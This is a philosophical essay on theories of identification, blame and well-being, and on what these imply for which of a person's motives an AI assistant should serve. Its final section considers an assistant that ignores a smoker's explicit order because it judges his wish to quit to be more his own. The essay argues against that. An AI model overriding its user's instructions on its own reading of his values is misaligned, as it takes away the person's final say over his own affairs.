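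Fischer (2010), in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*, accepts only half of this. He thinks that an autonomous agent must be responsible, but that autonomy also involves something he can describe only in metaphors such as listening to one's own voice. He suspects "mission creep" in Frankfurt's use of identification, which in 1971 was meant to supply the freedom that responsibility requires and later helped to specify the true self. Radoilska objects that contrasting autonomy with responsibility makes them look more unified than they are. She thinks that if autonomy means self-government and responsibility means accountability, both depend on the same basic kind of agency, which we assess over a whole life for autonomy and act by act for responsibility.

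Oshana, McKenna and Fischer agree that a person can be responsible without being autonomous, which is the possibility that matters for an assistant. Suppose a submissive man has let his brother run his life for years, and he writes a cruel letter to a cousin because his brother told him to. He may be to blame for the letter, but it would be strange for his assistant to conclude from this that he wants help being cruel to the cousin.

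### Lowering the requirement

The most direct defence is to weaken the conditions for identification, so that people count as identifying with more of the acts we blame them for. Gorman imagines a man who kills as a hobby. One morning the man has to choose between a killing spree and the gym. He gives some weight to both and decides that he most wants to act on his desire to exercise, which also fits his values and plans better. Then his will fails and he kills people instead. On Frankfurt's original rule, he has acted on a desire that he didn't want to act on, just as the unwilling addict does, yet the killings clearly reflect on him.

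Gorman's solution is to require only partial endorsement. In another example, Theresa is at work and wants to finish an assignment, write thank-you emails to her relatives, and slap her boss. She gives some weight to the assignment and the emails, and decides on the assignment. The urge to slap her boss just pops into her head, and she gives it no weight. If she drifts off into writing emails, she is still doing something she wanted for herself, though not what she most wanted to do. But if she slaps her boss, something has gone badly wrong, and the slap does not represent her. A person doesn't have to reflect like this each time, as long as she would give the desire some weight if she did.

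Gorman adds a further condition to deal with people who give in to an urge only to make it stop. Bratman describes an addict who knows his craving will soon overpower him and takes the drug now because resisting is so painful. Many people with Tourette syndrome give in to their tics for a similar reason. Someone who utters a slur to relieve an unbearable urge has, in a sense, endorsed acting on the urge, but he is very different from someone who enjoys using slurs to hurt people. So Gorman requires *approval*, which is endorsement with some aim besides getting rid of the desire.

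In the account's final form, an act is attributable to a person if and only if her mental states, including those that produced the act, ensure that she would be sufficiently likely to want to act on the desire, with some such further aim, if she reflected on it at the time. Gorman keeps the person's actual mood fixed when asking what she would want. This gives the right answer in the quarrel. If the man had stopped to reflect while still furious, he would probably have given some weight to hurting his friend, so the insults are his own even if he feels differently the next morning.

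The account also distinguishes two women who both shout "chew with your mouth closed!" at a dinner party. One has cared about table manners since childhood. She knows shouting will only offend people, but part of her thinks somebody ought to say it. The other has misophonia, a condition in which ordinary sounds such as chewing trigger intense anger. She sees nothing wrong with chewing noisily, even when she is angriest, and her only reason to shout is to relieve the pressure. Both act out of anger, but Gorman holds only the first responsible.

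Minimal approval less clearly covers the woman who hates her racial disgust. If she would give it no weight even while feeling it, her reaction is not attributable to her on Gorman's account, and Gorman takes attributability to be necessary for the familiar kind of blame. Arpaly would still blame her. Gorman could reply that such complete alienation is rare, and that most people who claim it do give the motive a little weight. That may be true of many people who struggle with prejudice, but it does not answer Arpaly's point about those who give the motive no weight.

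Zhang, in *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse*, links the deep self to responsibility in a different way. A woman with a stomach ulcer has resolved to avoid spicy food, but weakens and puts too much red pepper in her meal. Zhang accepts that a person can be blameworthy for a wrong that does not express her deep self. But she must have a deep self for which she is responsible, which requires that at some point in her life she had an unimpeded opportunity to develop and use an ability to shape it. This may well be a better theory of blame, but because the deep self no longer has to be the source of the act, knowing that someone is to blame would not tell a designer which of her motives are her own.

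### Experiments on blame

All of these arguments appeal to what people ordinarily think about blame, and some philosophers have surveyed people to find out. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) gave three groups of 30 students at Bowling Green State University different versions of JoJo's story. The students rated his blameworthiness from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). When the story did not mention his upbringing, the mean was 5.8. When it said that he grew up at his father's side in a country cut off from the outside world, the mean was 4.77, a statistically significant drop. The third version added that he spent a year abroad at the age of 21 and learned that other leaders treat their subjects with respect, which raised the mean only to 4.93.

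Wolf expected readers to agree that JoJo is not responsible, but no student who read about his isolated upbringing thought he was entirely blameless. Faraci and Shoemaker conclude that Wolf's example does not show that a theory of the deep self needs a sanity condition. They had expected the year abroad to increase blame, and they suspect the sample may have been too small to show the effect.

In 2014 Faraci and Shoemaker studied praise as well as blame, using stories about a racist called Tom. In one pair of stories he spits on a black man who has fallen over, and in the other he goes against his own moral beliefs and helps the man up, much as Huckleberry Finn helps Jim. Tom has either grown up among racists on an isolated island or become a racist despite being taught to respect everyone. The isolated upbringing lowered blame for spitting from 6.68 to 5.4 and raised praise for helping from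 4.28 to 5.40. In *Good Selves, True Selves*, they repeated the study online with 307 people and also asked whether the act expressed Tom's true self, "the person he really is deep down inside". Growing up among racists made the spitting seem less expressive of his true self, but did not have that effect for the helping. These ratings statistically explained part of the pattern in praise and blame, although this time the upbringing made little difference to praise.

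This result seemed to favour theories of the deep self, but Faraci and Shoemaker had not measured whether people thought Tom could tell right from wrong. In *Blame Mitigation*, Daigle and Demaree-Cotton (2021) measured both this and people's views of the agent's deep self. Their first study gave 413 people a version of the spitting story that stated that Tom is a racist deep down, and varied only his upbringing. Their second gave 302 people a story about a man who kicks and spits on someone who has fallen over. Depending on the version, he acts out of a paranoid delusion, the callousness of a psychopath, or a football rivalry. The table shows the mean ratings, again from 1 to 7.

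| Version of the story | Blameworthy | Act expressed his true self | Able to recognise that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good upbringing | 6.68 | 6.36 | 5.13 |
| Bad upbringing | 6.05 | 5.64 | 4.19 |
| Football rivalry, no illness | 6.75 | 5.87 | 5.02 |
| Psychopathy | 6.06 | 5.61 | 3.86 |
| Delusion | 4.33 | 3.60 | 2.59 |

Both kinds of judgment helped to explain why people reduced blame. A bad upbringing lowered blame by 0.63 of a point. Ratings of Tom's true self accounted for about 0.25 of that, and ratings of his ability to recognise the wrong for about 0.09. Blame was 2.42 points lower for the man with delusions than for the football fan, and the same two ratings accounted for 0.71 and 0.24 of that difference. Whether people thought he could motivate himself to do the right thing made no detectable difference.

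Daigle and Demaree-Cotton asked 91 people to justify their judgments, and 79 gave usable answers. Of these, 42 per cent mentioned what the man could understand or be moved by, and only 9 per cent mentioned anything like a deep self, even though the researchers counted answers as "deep self" very generously.

So there is some evidence that ordinary blame depends on a notion of the true self, but it does not single out any theory of identification, and the notion leaves much of the pattern unexplained. The participants rated blame before they rated the true self, so some may have adjusted their view of Tom's self to fit the blame they had already given him. The question about who he "really is deep inside" also differs from the tests that Frankfurt, Watson and Gorman use. Daigle and Demaree-Cotton themselves note that people may be thinking of an unchanging essence, which is not what those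 three philosophers mean by a deep self.

### The breadth dilemma

None of these writers draws a conclusion about what an AI should serve, but their cases suggest one. Suppose a designer adopts a theory of identification because it fits our judgments about blame, and tells an assistant to serve whatever the theory selects. To fit those judgments, the theory must be broad enough to select the man's resentment of his friend, because he is to blame for acting on it. It must also select the murderer's love of killing, which he gave some weight even while planning to go to the gym. If Arpaly is right about the woman who hates her own racial disgust, it must select the disgust as well. Few people would want an AI to try to satisfy these motives.

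The designer could instead choose a stricter theory, on which an attitude is a person's own only if he wholeheartedly supports it or it fits his considered judgments. This theory excludes the man's resentment and disgust. But he is still to blame for his insults, so the theory no longer matches our judgments about blame, and the designer can't cite those judgments as evidence that it correctly identifies what is the man's own.

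In Yudkowsky's story of Fred and Steve, Fred's disapproval of his own hatred keeps killing Steve out of his volition. But if Fred did kill Steve, everyone would blame him, and his disapproval would be a poor excuse. So the rule that excludes the hatred from Fred's volition cannot be a rule about which acts he would be responsible for.

Other evidence could support a stricter theory, but it isn't obvious what. Arpaly raises the problem by comparing Frankfurt with Velleman. Velleman denies that the sudden break with the friend is autonomous, because the man took no active part in it. Frankfurt could say it is autonomous if it came from deep enough in the man's will. Arpaly asks what they are disagreeing about, and which intuitions could settle it, if neither means to say anything about blame or about when others may interfere with a person's decisions. A designer choosing between their theories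 would need an answer, since an assistant might end up acting on one of them.

Strict tests of identification exclude only the spite and prejudice that people are ashamed of. A man who is proud of his grudge passes most of these tests, and so does JoJo.

Two replies might weaken the dilemma. The first is that some spite is harmless, and perhaps an assistant should leave a rude cousin off the guest list if its employer wants that. This is reasonable, but it applies only when the spite is harmless, and theories of identification provide no test for that. The second is that a designer could let the assistant serve a broad set of motives while giving very little weight to those the person barely approves of. But the weights would need their own justification, and blame is unlikely to provide one, since the murderer's killings are still a serious matter even though he preferred the gym.

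### Filtering the broad set

A more promising reply is that the AI could take the broad set and remove whatever is immoral. The murderer's love of killing would count as his own, but the AI would refuse to serve it. This would give sensible answers in most of the cases above, but it leaves open how much of those answers comes from the theory of identification.

If the filter uses a moral standard that doesn't depend on the person, it would remove the murderer's love of killing whether it was applied to all his desires or only to those he identifies with. Identification would still matter for motives that are morally innocent but not the person's own, such as an urge to tic, or a craving that someone gives in to only to stop it. This contribution is real but small. A theory as broad as Gorman's would not exclude the craving of a smoker who is trying to quit but still rather enjoys cigarettes,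 and this is the kind of conflict where we might have hoped for guidance.

The designer could use the person's own moral beliefs to avoid imposing anyone else's, but this would be Watson's test again, and it would fail in the same cases. The target would keep JoJo's cruelty, which he thinks is right, and drop Huck's loyalty to Jim, which he thinks is wrong. An assistant that served Huck's remaining values would help him turn Jim in.

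The idea of a true self may not remove the need for a separate moral filter. There is evidence that people apply a moral standard when they judge what someone's true self is, but the standard appears to be their own. Faraci and Shoemaker describe a study by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe about Mark, an evangelical Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Among liberals, 57 per cent thought that his feelings expressed his true self and his beliefs were peripheral, compared with about 26 per cent of conservatives. When Mark was instead a secular humanist who approved of homosexuality but had negative feelings about same-sex couples, 38 per cent of liberals and 68 per cent of conservatives thought that only his feelings expressed his true self. If designers relied on their own sense of who the evangelical Mark really is, his assistant might encourage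 him to date men or help him resist his attraction to them, depending on the designers' politics.

A designer can be more open about the filter by treating it as a limit on what an assistant may do for anyone. A secretary can refuse to post an abusive letter without deciding whether her employer's anger is his own. She refuses because the letter would harm its recipient, and she would still refuse if her employer endorsed it after long reflection.

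## Whether getting what one identifies with makes one better off

A limit on harming other people does not settle what would be good for the secretary's employer himself. If "own" in the transfer argument means what is good for the person, a theory of identification has to agree with the correct theory of well-being, whatever that is.

Getting what one identifies with is most likely to make one better off if the *desire-satisfaction theory* is true, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that he gets what he wants. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) states the simplest version. Every satisfied desire is good for the person in proportion to its intensity, every frustrated desire is bad for him in the same proportion, and the value of a life, or of any part of it, is the sum. If a woman satisfies desires of intensity 5 and 3 during an afternoon and fails to satisfy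 one of intensity 2, the afternoon is worth 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 to her. Only *basic* desires count, meaning desires for something for its own sake. Someone who turns on a CD player to hear a band benefits from hearing the band, not from the player's being on. The person must also still have the desire when it is satisfied. A man who orders a gadget after a night of infomercials gains nothing if he no longer wants it when it arrives.

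The theory allows that getting what we want can be bad for us. If a thirsty man drinks from a polluted river, quenching his thirst is good for him in itself but bad for him all things considered, because the sickness that follows frustrates more and stronger desires.

Many philosophers think the desire theory of well-being should be more selective about which desires it counts. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, lists their proposals and rejects them all. Some proposals count only the desires a person would have if fully informed, or only desires about the person's own life. Others count only second-order desires, or only autonomous ones, and these two come close to letting identification determine what benefits a person.

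### A slice of pizza and a month without cigarettes

Suppose you and a good friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You tell your friend that you couldn't eat another thing. You crave the slice all evening, but you wouldn't change your decision, because you think it was the right and selfless one. Eating the slice would have had no bad effects. Heathwood calls this case Pig Slice, and he thinks you acted against your own interest, if only slightly.

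He doesn't discuss identification here, but the case is easy to describe in those terms. You wanted your generous desire to be the one that moved you, you were satisfied with wanting this, and you judged that giving the slice away was more worthwhile than eating it. The desire for pizza may also be your own, since you see nothing shameful in it, but you sided with the generous one. So you got what you most identified with, but you would have been better off with the pizza.

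In a more extreme example from Derek Parfit, you talk with a stranger on a train and form a strong desire that her illness be cured. She recovers, but you never hear about it. Your desire may have been wholehearted, but it is hard to believe that her recovery makes your life go better.

Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, explains such cases by suggesting that a desire can have a *target*, the person for whose sake someone has it, in addition to the usual owner, object and strength. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and the object and strength of his desire could be the same either way. Barrett proposes that getting something benefits you only if you want it for your own sake. You wanted the stranger to recover for her sake, and your friend to have the pizza for your friend's sake. Barrett admits he can't define "for the sake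 of" in other terms, but he thinks it no more mysterious than the strength of a desire. If he is right, identification is not enough for benefit, because people can identify completely with what they want for others.

Heathwood's other example is about someone who acts for his own good. A smoker resolves to quit because he knows that cigarettes cause cancer. For a month he craves them almost constantly, but each day he manages not to smoke. Eventually the craving goes away, and he is grateful. Quitting was good for him, but the month itself was miserable, even though at every moment he did what he most wanted. Heathwood then changes the example so that an unrelated brain aneurysm kills the man at the end of the month. In that case, he would have been better off smoking. He closely resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, except that he resists his craving and acts on the desire he identifies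 with.

A defender of identification could reply that the smoker wanted to avoid cigarettes only as a means to staying healthy. If we count only basic desires that a person identifies with, his abstinence is no benefit in itself, so the example no longer counts against the theory. Heathwood used to restrict the theory to basic desires but now doubts that restriction. A father who badly wants to see top grades on his son's report card seems to benefit from seeing them, even if he wants them only for what they will lead to. The reply also doesn't help with Pig Slice, since you may want to be generous to a friend for its own sake.

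### An enjoyment that its owner rejects

In the opposite case, someone benefits from something she disowns. Suppose a literary critic loves romance novels and wishes she didn't. She thinks the books are worthless and has a policy of giving her taste for them no weight. Yet when she reads one in the evening, she laughs, forgets her deadlines and goes to bed happy. The reading takes no time from anything else she wants to do, and her disapproval doesn't spoil her enjoyment while she reads.

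Frankfurt's original rule excludes her desire to read these books, because she doesn't want it to move her, and his later rule classes it as an outlaw. Watson's test excludes it too if she sees no value even in the pleasure of reading them. Bratman's test excludes it because of her policy, and Sripada's because she would be glad to lose it. Sayre-McCord and Smith's robustness test probably includes it if it has survived years of disapproval.

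The desire theory implies that these evenings are good for her in themselves. So does hedonism, the view that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. This conclusion is hard to deny, because if a friend asked her on Monday whether she'd had a nice evening, it would be strange for her to say no. But anyone who thinks that people benefit only from what they identify with has to say that the evening didn't benefit her, except perhaps by putting her in a better mood for work.

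A more extreme case supports the other side. In *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, Raibley (2010) imagines a person who finds the idea of drug-induced ecstasy repugnant and frightening. Somebody tricks her into spending the rest of her life on a high so absorbing that she never regains the ability to reflect on it. Standard forms of hedonism imply that her life goes fantastically well, which Raibley thinks is clearly wrong. The desire theory may well imply the same, because by then she wants only what she is getting.

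Raibley's case does suggest that present enjoyment isn't all that matters. But the woman in it has also lost her family, her work and her ability to think, whereas the critic has lost nothing. To test whether disowning the pleasure matters, we can imagine someone who had always longed for exactly this kind of life. If her endless high also seems a poor life, as it does to many people, then disowning the pleasure isn't what makes such a life poor.

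### Being attracted and being disposed to act

Heathwood's own solution to Pig Slice depends on an ambiguity in the word "want". He illustrates it with a story from the philosopher Justin Gosling. After working all morning, a man longs for a walk in the country. As he gets up, a note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on his company. He reluctantly visits the acquaintance to cheer him up. Afterwards he might truthfully say that he hadn't wanted to visit at all. But nobody forced him, so in another sense he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted the walk.

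The man had a *behavioural desire* to visit his acquaintance, meaning that he was disposed to do whatever he believed would bring the visit about. We can rank such desires by asking what he would choose, and what he would choose if that option were not available. But he was *genuinely attracted* only to the walk. A person is genuinely attracted to something if it appeals to him, he is at least somewhat enthusiastic about it, and he tends to view it with pleasure. People can feel this way about a job offer or their candidate winning an election, not only about the objects of bodily urges.

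Heathwood argues that only genuine attractions matter for well-being. Suppose you give a friend the last slice, although the idea of eating it yourself appeals to you and the idea of your friend eating it doesn't. On his view, giving it away leaves you worse off. Similarly, a smoker who abstains for a month frustrates a strong attraction for the sake of something that has no real appeal for him at the time.

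Heathwood admits that real cases are usually messier. You might enjoy seeing your friend eat the slice, or guilt might have ruined it for you if you had eaten it yourself. If these feelings are strong enough, giving the slice away was best for you, and he thinks the theory should allow this. A person's ideals can affect his well-being as long as he cares about them warmly rather than grudgingly subscribing to them.

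For this reason Heathwood doesn't exclude desires because of what they are about, whether they are first-order or higher-order, or how they arose. A sports fan may want most of all for her team to win, and the win is good for her even though the desire isn't about her own life. In the earlier paper, he similarly says that the infomercial gadget has made its buyer better off if he remains pleased with it, and that a desire isn't defective just because an objectionable process produced it.

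He treats desires about desires in the same way. He describes a recovering heroin addict who has come to love the ritual of injecting, apart from the drug's effects. The addict relapses but gets no high. The ritual benefits him slightly, but his disappointment and his aversion to relapsing probably outweigh that benefit. The aversion therefore counts according to its strength, but it doesn't remove his attraction to the ritual from the calculation, as it might if only desires he identified with counted.

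Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, doubts that there are two kinds of desire here. A single desire can start out enthusiastic, turn into bare motivation and become enthusiastic again, without any change in what the person wants. He thinks this suggests one state with two aspects. Heathwood can probably accept this, since he says he could make all the same points about a single state that influences the will to one degree and has felt force to another.

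### Urges that seem to do us no good

The critic and Pig Slice make identification look irrelevant to benefit, but other examples make it look essential. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit will keep you well supplied. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life goes on as before. On the simple desire theory, he has made your life better by giving you a strong desire that you satisfy every day.

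Warren Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He can't see how this gives him any reason to turn on radios, even when doing so would have no downside for him. Quinn was arguing against a theory of reasons, but Heathwood extends the point to well-being, because if turning on a radio benefited Quinn, he would have a reason to do it.

A theory of identification has a simple explanation of both cases, which is that the urges are not the person's own. Parfit's drug produced your craving, nothing you care about depends on the craving, and you would presumably be happy to lose it.

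Parfit's solution was to count only *global* desires, which are about one's whole life or some large part of it. You may prefer a life without the drug, even though it contains fewer satisfied desires. But a global preference can also be self-sacrificing. Heathwood describes someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five strangers. He may, on the whole, prefer the life that ends there, but he would have fared better if he had left the trolley alone. A theory that adds up all of a person's desires can explain why, because he loses every satisfaction he would have had later, but such a theory has trouble explaining why the life with the drug isn't better.

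### The concerns at the centre of a self

Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, argues that desire theories of well-being need an account of the self. Defining a person's well-being as getting what she wants is attractive because it explains why her well-being matters to her. But people care much more about some of their desires than others, and they repudiate a few, so merely having a desire can't explain why satisfying it should matter to her.

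Noggle pictures a person's motives as a web. A few general desires at the centre support most of the others. Some of these, such as desires for food, love, self-esteem and pleasure, are probably built into everyone. Others are the values and projects of a particular person, such as honesty or raising a family. Whims and passing states of mind are at the edge, where they can change without changing who she is.

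Noggle then imagines that events turn him into a neo-Nazi. He would still be the same human being, but he could not now identify with that future self, who would reject everything he currently cares about. So Noggle thinks we have to assess someone's well-being from a point of view that she could take up without losing her central concerns. On his view, less central desires count only after correction for mistakes, such as not wanting a cat because one wrongly believes one is allergic.

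Noggle's theory makes the self important to well-being, but his account of the self differs from that of the hierarchical theories. He thinks higher-order desires usually get their content from core desires, and that when the two conflict, the core desires make the person who she is. So the critic's disapproval of her Sunday evenings doesn't automatically prevent them from contributing to her well-being. They might even satisfy the core desire for pleasure that she shares with everyone else.

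Core desires can also conflict. Noggle describes Randy, a man deeply committed to Ayn Rand's philosophy of selfishness. Other people find Randy rude and dogmatic, and he would like to be less lonely. If friendship is also one of his core values, either living by his creed or having friends would improve his life, but he can't have both. Noggle says this may be tragic, but there is no guarantee that all goods can be realised at once.

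Noggle also accepts that evil people may flourish by satisfying evil desires, so a tyrant like JoJo might be very well off.

The neo-Nazi example is persuasive, but it involves losing the whole centre of the web at once, so it does not show that pleasures at the edge are worth little. If, in Pig Slice, generosity is one of your core values and the craving is a passing whim, Noggle's theory seems to imply that you were better off giving the slice away. He could reply that the craving draws on core desires for food and pleasure. But then both generosity and the craving involve something central, and the theory needs some other way to compare them.

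### Fulfilling one's values

Raibley gives identification a more direct role in well-being. He starts from Wayne Sumner's condition that a theory of well-being should make your welfare depend on "the things you care about, attach importance to, regard as mattering". Raibley thinks the simple desire theory fails this condition. A woman in a restaurant may intensely want the waiter to come back with some ketchup, and an enraged driver may want revenge on another driver even more intensely. Satisfying these desires doesn't seem to benefit them much, even for the moment.

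Raibley therefore bases well-being on *valuing*. A person values something if she has a favourable attitude towards it, such as desire, enjoyment or love, and stably identifies with that attitude. She need not think it objectively worthwhile, though Watson's original test suggests she must. For example, she can value finishing a marathon without having a view on whether marathons are important. On Raibley's theory, a person does well if she has values, actively realises them, and keeps the physical and psychological attributes that dispose her to continue doing so.

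In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Valerie Tiberius, who also defends a value-fulfilment theory, describes a trade-off in which the more we define well-being in terms of people's psychology, the less it looks like something of real value that could be an important aim in life. This helps explain the appeal of theories based on values, which stay within a person's psychology but leave out trivial desires, such as a desire for ketchup.

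Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, makes two objections to these theories. One is that babies, many animals and some adults can't value anything in the required sense but can obviously do well or badly. A defender can reply that other things also benefit people directly, and Raibley allows that some feelings do. But then it is hard to see why the critic's pleasure in her romances shouldn't count as well.

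The other objection is that a desire theory can reduce the importance of the ketchup without mentioning identification. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that the benefit of satisfying a desire depends on its average strength over its lifetime multiplied by how long the person has had it, with each extra unit of time adding less than the one before. A moderate desire to finish writing a book, held for years, could then matter more than a violent urge to shout at a driver. The proposal works well for fleeting desires, but not for a craving that has lasted for decades, because it treats satisfying the craving as more beneficial the longer the person has had it. Mariqueo-Russell replies that addiction usually frustrates more desires than it satisfies, so it is still bad for people overall.

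Value-fulfilment theories also have to account for values that harm the people who hold them. Raibley notes Arpaly's argument that the desires of people with anorexia may fit their picture of themselves without representing their interests. He answers that a desire is a reliable guide to someone's good only if it is *wholehearted*, which requires it to fit her more basic appetites and wants as well as her higher-order attitudes. This seems sensible, but it makes a person's good depend partly on her appetites, even when she disowns them. Raibley revises his approach in *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (2013), acknowledging objections about self-sacrifice and about values that don't fit physical and emotional needs.

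### From responsibility to welfare

Unlike these arguments, Haji's *Freedom and Value* (2009) starts from moral responsibility, which makes it especially relevant to the transfer argument. Haji treats the value of a life as the sum of the values of its smallest valuable parts, such as episodes in which a person takes pleasure in some fact for its own sake. He argues that such a pleasure is worth more if it is free in the sense that moral responsibility requires. He also considers adding an authenticity requirement to desire theories.

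Suppose a scientist secretly gives a man a passion for collecting stamps. Many people would feel that his delight in a rare stamp benefits him less than it would if he had developed the passion in the normal way. A theory of which attitudes are his own might explain the difference. Heathwood would presumably reply, as he does about the infomercial, that an objectionable origin isn't enough to cancel the benefit. And a pleasure can benefit someone who isn't responsible for it. Someone who enjoys the smell of bread as she passes a bakery did nothing to earn or choose that enjoyment, but it seems no less good for her.

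Even if Haji is right that free pleasures are better, that alone would not link identification to benefit. Haji distinguishes the value of a life for the person who lives it from the value of the world that contains it, and the extra value might belong only to the world. Philosophers also disagree about what the relevant freedom is. Haji mentions Frankfurt's view that it consists in identifying with the desires that move one to act, but also the views that it requires having had an alternative or being sensitive to reasons. On those other views, a pleasure could be free regardless of what the person identifies with.

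Sripada makes the broadest claim. He expects a single deep self to help explain responsibility, reasons for action and happiness. This is plausible for the parent who cares about her daughter. Her caring helps explain why driving the girl to football practice reflects well on her, why she has a reason to do it, and why she is happy when her daughter plays well. Heathwood could agree that the daughter's success benefits the parent. Caring involves feelings, so satisfying a care usually satisfies a genuine attraction too.

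The claim is much less plausible if it means that people benefit only from what they care about. Most people enjoy many things they would hardly miss. Happiness is also not obviously the same as benefit. Some philosophers think that deception makes a husband's life worse even if he is happy and never finds out. So even if his deep self helped to explain his happiness, we might learn little from it about how well off he is.

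### Explaining the addict without identification

Heathwood thinks Parfit's addict is probably like Quinn's radio man. Each morning the addict is disposed to take the drug but has no enthusiasm for it. His desire is only behavioural, so satisfying it doesn't benefit him, and there is no need to ask whether the desire is his own.

Heathwood accepts that the injections benefit the addict if the drug appeals to him and goes on appealing to him while he takes it, even if he wishes he weren't addicted. He thinks the word "addiction" misleads us. Ordinary addictions interfere with people's work, health and relationships, but the addiction in Parfit's example has none of these effects. Giving someone an attraction that he can easily satisfy without harm is more like introducing him to a new food or hobby.

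Raibley, by contrast, thinks the drug produces intense, warm desires of the kind Heathwood counts, and that satisfying them still does the addict no good. If he is right about the desires, Heathwood's only remaining reply is the comparison with a hobby, which isn't very convincing when the hobby gives no pleasure.

But Parfit's description fits Heathwood's interpretation better, because the injection is not pleasant. In a note, Heathwood suggests that if you are genuinely attracted to something and believe you have it, you take pleasure in it. If so, an addict who knows he has had his injection and takes no pleasure in it is not attracted to it at that point. He may have been attracted to it a minute earlier, but then the drug is like the gadget that nobody wants once it arrives. Heathwood doesn't rely on this view of pleasure, and Raibley could reject it. But Raibley would then need the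 addict to be genuinely attracted to the injection and yet take no pleasure at all in having it, which is hard to imagine.

Heathwood's explanation therefore succeeds for Parfit's addict and the radio man. That does not refute the rival explanation, because each person lacks both attraction and identification. To find out which one matters, we can imagine the radio man having one without the other. The table compares the view that only attraction matters with the view that only identification does.

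| Version of the radio man | If attraction matters | If identification matters |
|---|---|---|
| Feels nothing and doesn't identify with the urge | No benefit | No benefit |
| Loves each burst of sound but disowns the urge | Benefit | No benefit |
| Feels nothing but endorses the urge | No benefit | Benefit |
| Loves each burst of sound and endorses the urge | Benefit | Benefit |

The man in the second row is like the critic, and he does seem to get something out of turning on radios. The man in the third row has decided that it is good for radios to be on, and has made it his policy to turn them on. If he feels nothing when he succeeds and wouldn't mind failing, success doesn't seem to be good for him just because it is his policy. Both cases favour Heathwood's view. A defender of identification may object that nobody who really cared about radios would be so indifferent. That may be true,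 but then caring includes attraction, and the attraction may be what makes success good for the person.

### Cases that still divide the two sides

Heathwood holds that there is no benefit without attraction. To defend this view, he imagines a being that plays chess, aims to win and usually does, but is not at all excited by winning or bothered by losing. Like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, it wins without feeling anything. Heathwood thinks winning does not benefit it, except perhaps in the sense in which sunshine is good for plants.

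People who lose their enthusiasm are a harder case. Mariqueo-Russell points out that people with anhedonia, a reduced capacity for pleasure that often accompanies depression, may feel little excitement about anything they pursue. At least when the condition is mild, it seems wrong to say that getting what they want never benefits them. Suppose a woman has worked for ten years to open a school in her village, and it opens while she is depressed. She still thinks it matters and wouldn't give it up, but she feels nothing that day. On Raibley's theory, the opening is very good for her, whereas on Heathwood's it can benefit her only later, if she recovers and is glad of it.

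Many people will agree with Raibley that the woman benefits. Her case is probably the best evidence that something like identification can contribute to a person's good without any present attraction. But a desire theorist could agree that she benefits without accepting Raibley's theory. Mariqueo-Russell thinks that severe depression often suppresses the motivating force of people's desires but leaves the desires in place. A strong desire might survive the loss of excitement in the same way. The woman would then benefit because she still wants the school, whether or not she identifies with wanting it.

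The critic is a harder case for Raibley. He could say that her pleasure benefits her a little, because it is one of the feelings that count directly toward well-being, or that she isn't wholehearted enough for her disapproval to settle the matter. Either answer makes her Sunday evenings good for her without her endorsement. He could instead say that they do her no good. Some people who care a great deal about living up to their own standards may agree, but a friend who wants to benefit her might still buy her a romance for her birthday.

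## Whether identification entitles an attitude to direct someone else's action

A friend doesn't need the critic's authority to buy her a romance, because it is a present she can leave unread. An assistant spends its employer's money and writes letters in his name, so it needs his authority for most of what it does. Suppose the smoker who is trying to quit, and has wanted to for years, has such an assistant. At eleven on a Friday night, he tells it to order him a carton of cigarettes.

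By most of the tests philosophers have proposed, the wish to quit represents where he stands on smoking, so it has agential authority. If that also gave it directive authority, the assistant should act on the wish and ignore the order. Enoch distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. Nonalienation is roughly living by one's deep commitments, and sovereignty is roughly having the final say. Ignoring the order might protect the smoker from alienation, but it would take the final say away from him.

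### Deciding for oneself and for somebody else

The special authority that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to a person's own judgment depends on the same agent judging and acting. When the smoker concludes that he should quit, he settles what he is to do. His assistant must still decide what it will do, and it can coherently doubt that his private conclusion settles that question.

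An attitude can have agential authority without directive authority. Suppose a man has privately decided to sell his car. The decision fits his values, and he has no doubts about it. A car dealer who has guessed all this still can't take the car and leave the money, because the man hasn't agreed to the sale. Directive authority can also exist without agential authority. Suppose a diner on a diet orders a dessert and despises herself for it. The waiter needn't find out whether she identifies with her craving before he brings the dessert, and she can't refuse to pay because she ordered it out of craving.

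Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, explains how an instruction differs from other evidence of what someone wants. Bob has had a stroke and needs an operation to place a feeding tube. He understands that the risks are minimal and the benefits substantial, but he refuses because he doesn't think the operation is worth the risk. Carl needs the same operation and refuses just as firmly, but he is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks and benefits, and has never been competent to make such decisions. Bob's doctor must not operate. The person who decides for Carl may also decide against the operation, perhaps because forcing it on him would do more harm than good. Both would explain the decision by saying that the patient insists he doesn't want it.

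Groll thinks the two refusals matter for different reasons. Bob's is *structurally decisive*, which means the doctor has to stop asking whether the operation would be good for him. Carl's can at most be *substantially decisive*, which means it is one part of what is good for him, though it may count for enough to settle the matter. Groll then imagines a doctor who tells Bob she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob gets what he wants because he wants it, but he can still complain that the decision wasn't hers to make.

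Groll contrasts orders with testimony. If I know that a claim is false, your testimony gives me no reason to believe it. But your demand can give me a reason to act even when I know that following it will do no good, because you are entitled to make it.

An AI that treats instructions purely as evidence of what people value puts all its users in Carl's position. The smoker's order and his years of complaints about smoking are both evidence, and the complaints will probably outweigh the order. The AI may then be right about what he values, just as Bob's doctor may be right about what is good for Bob.

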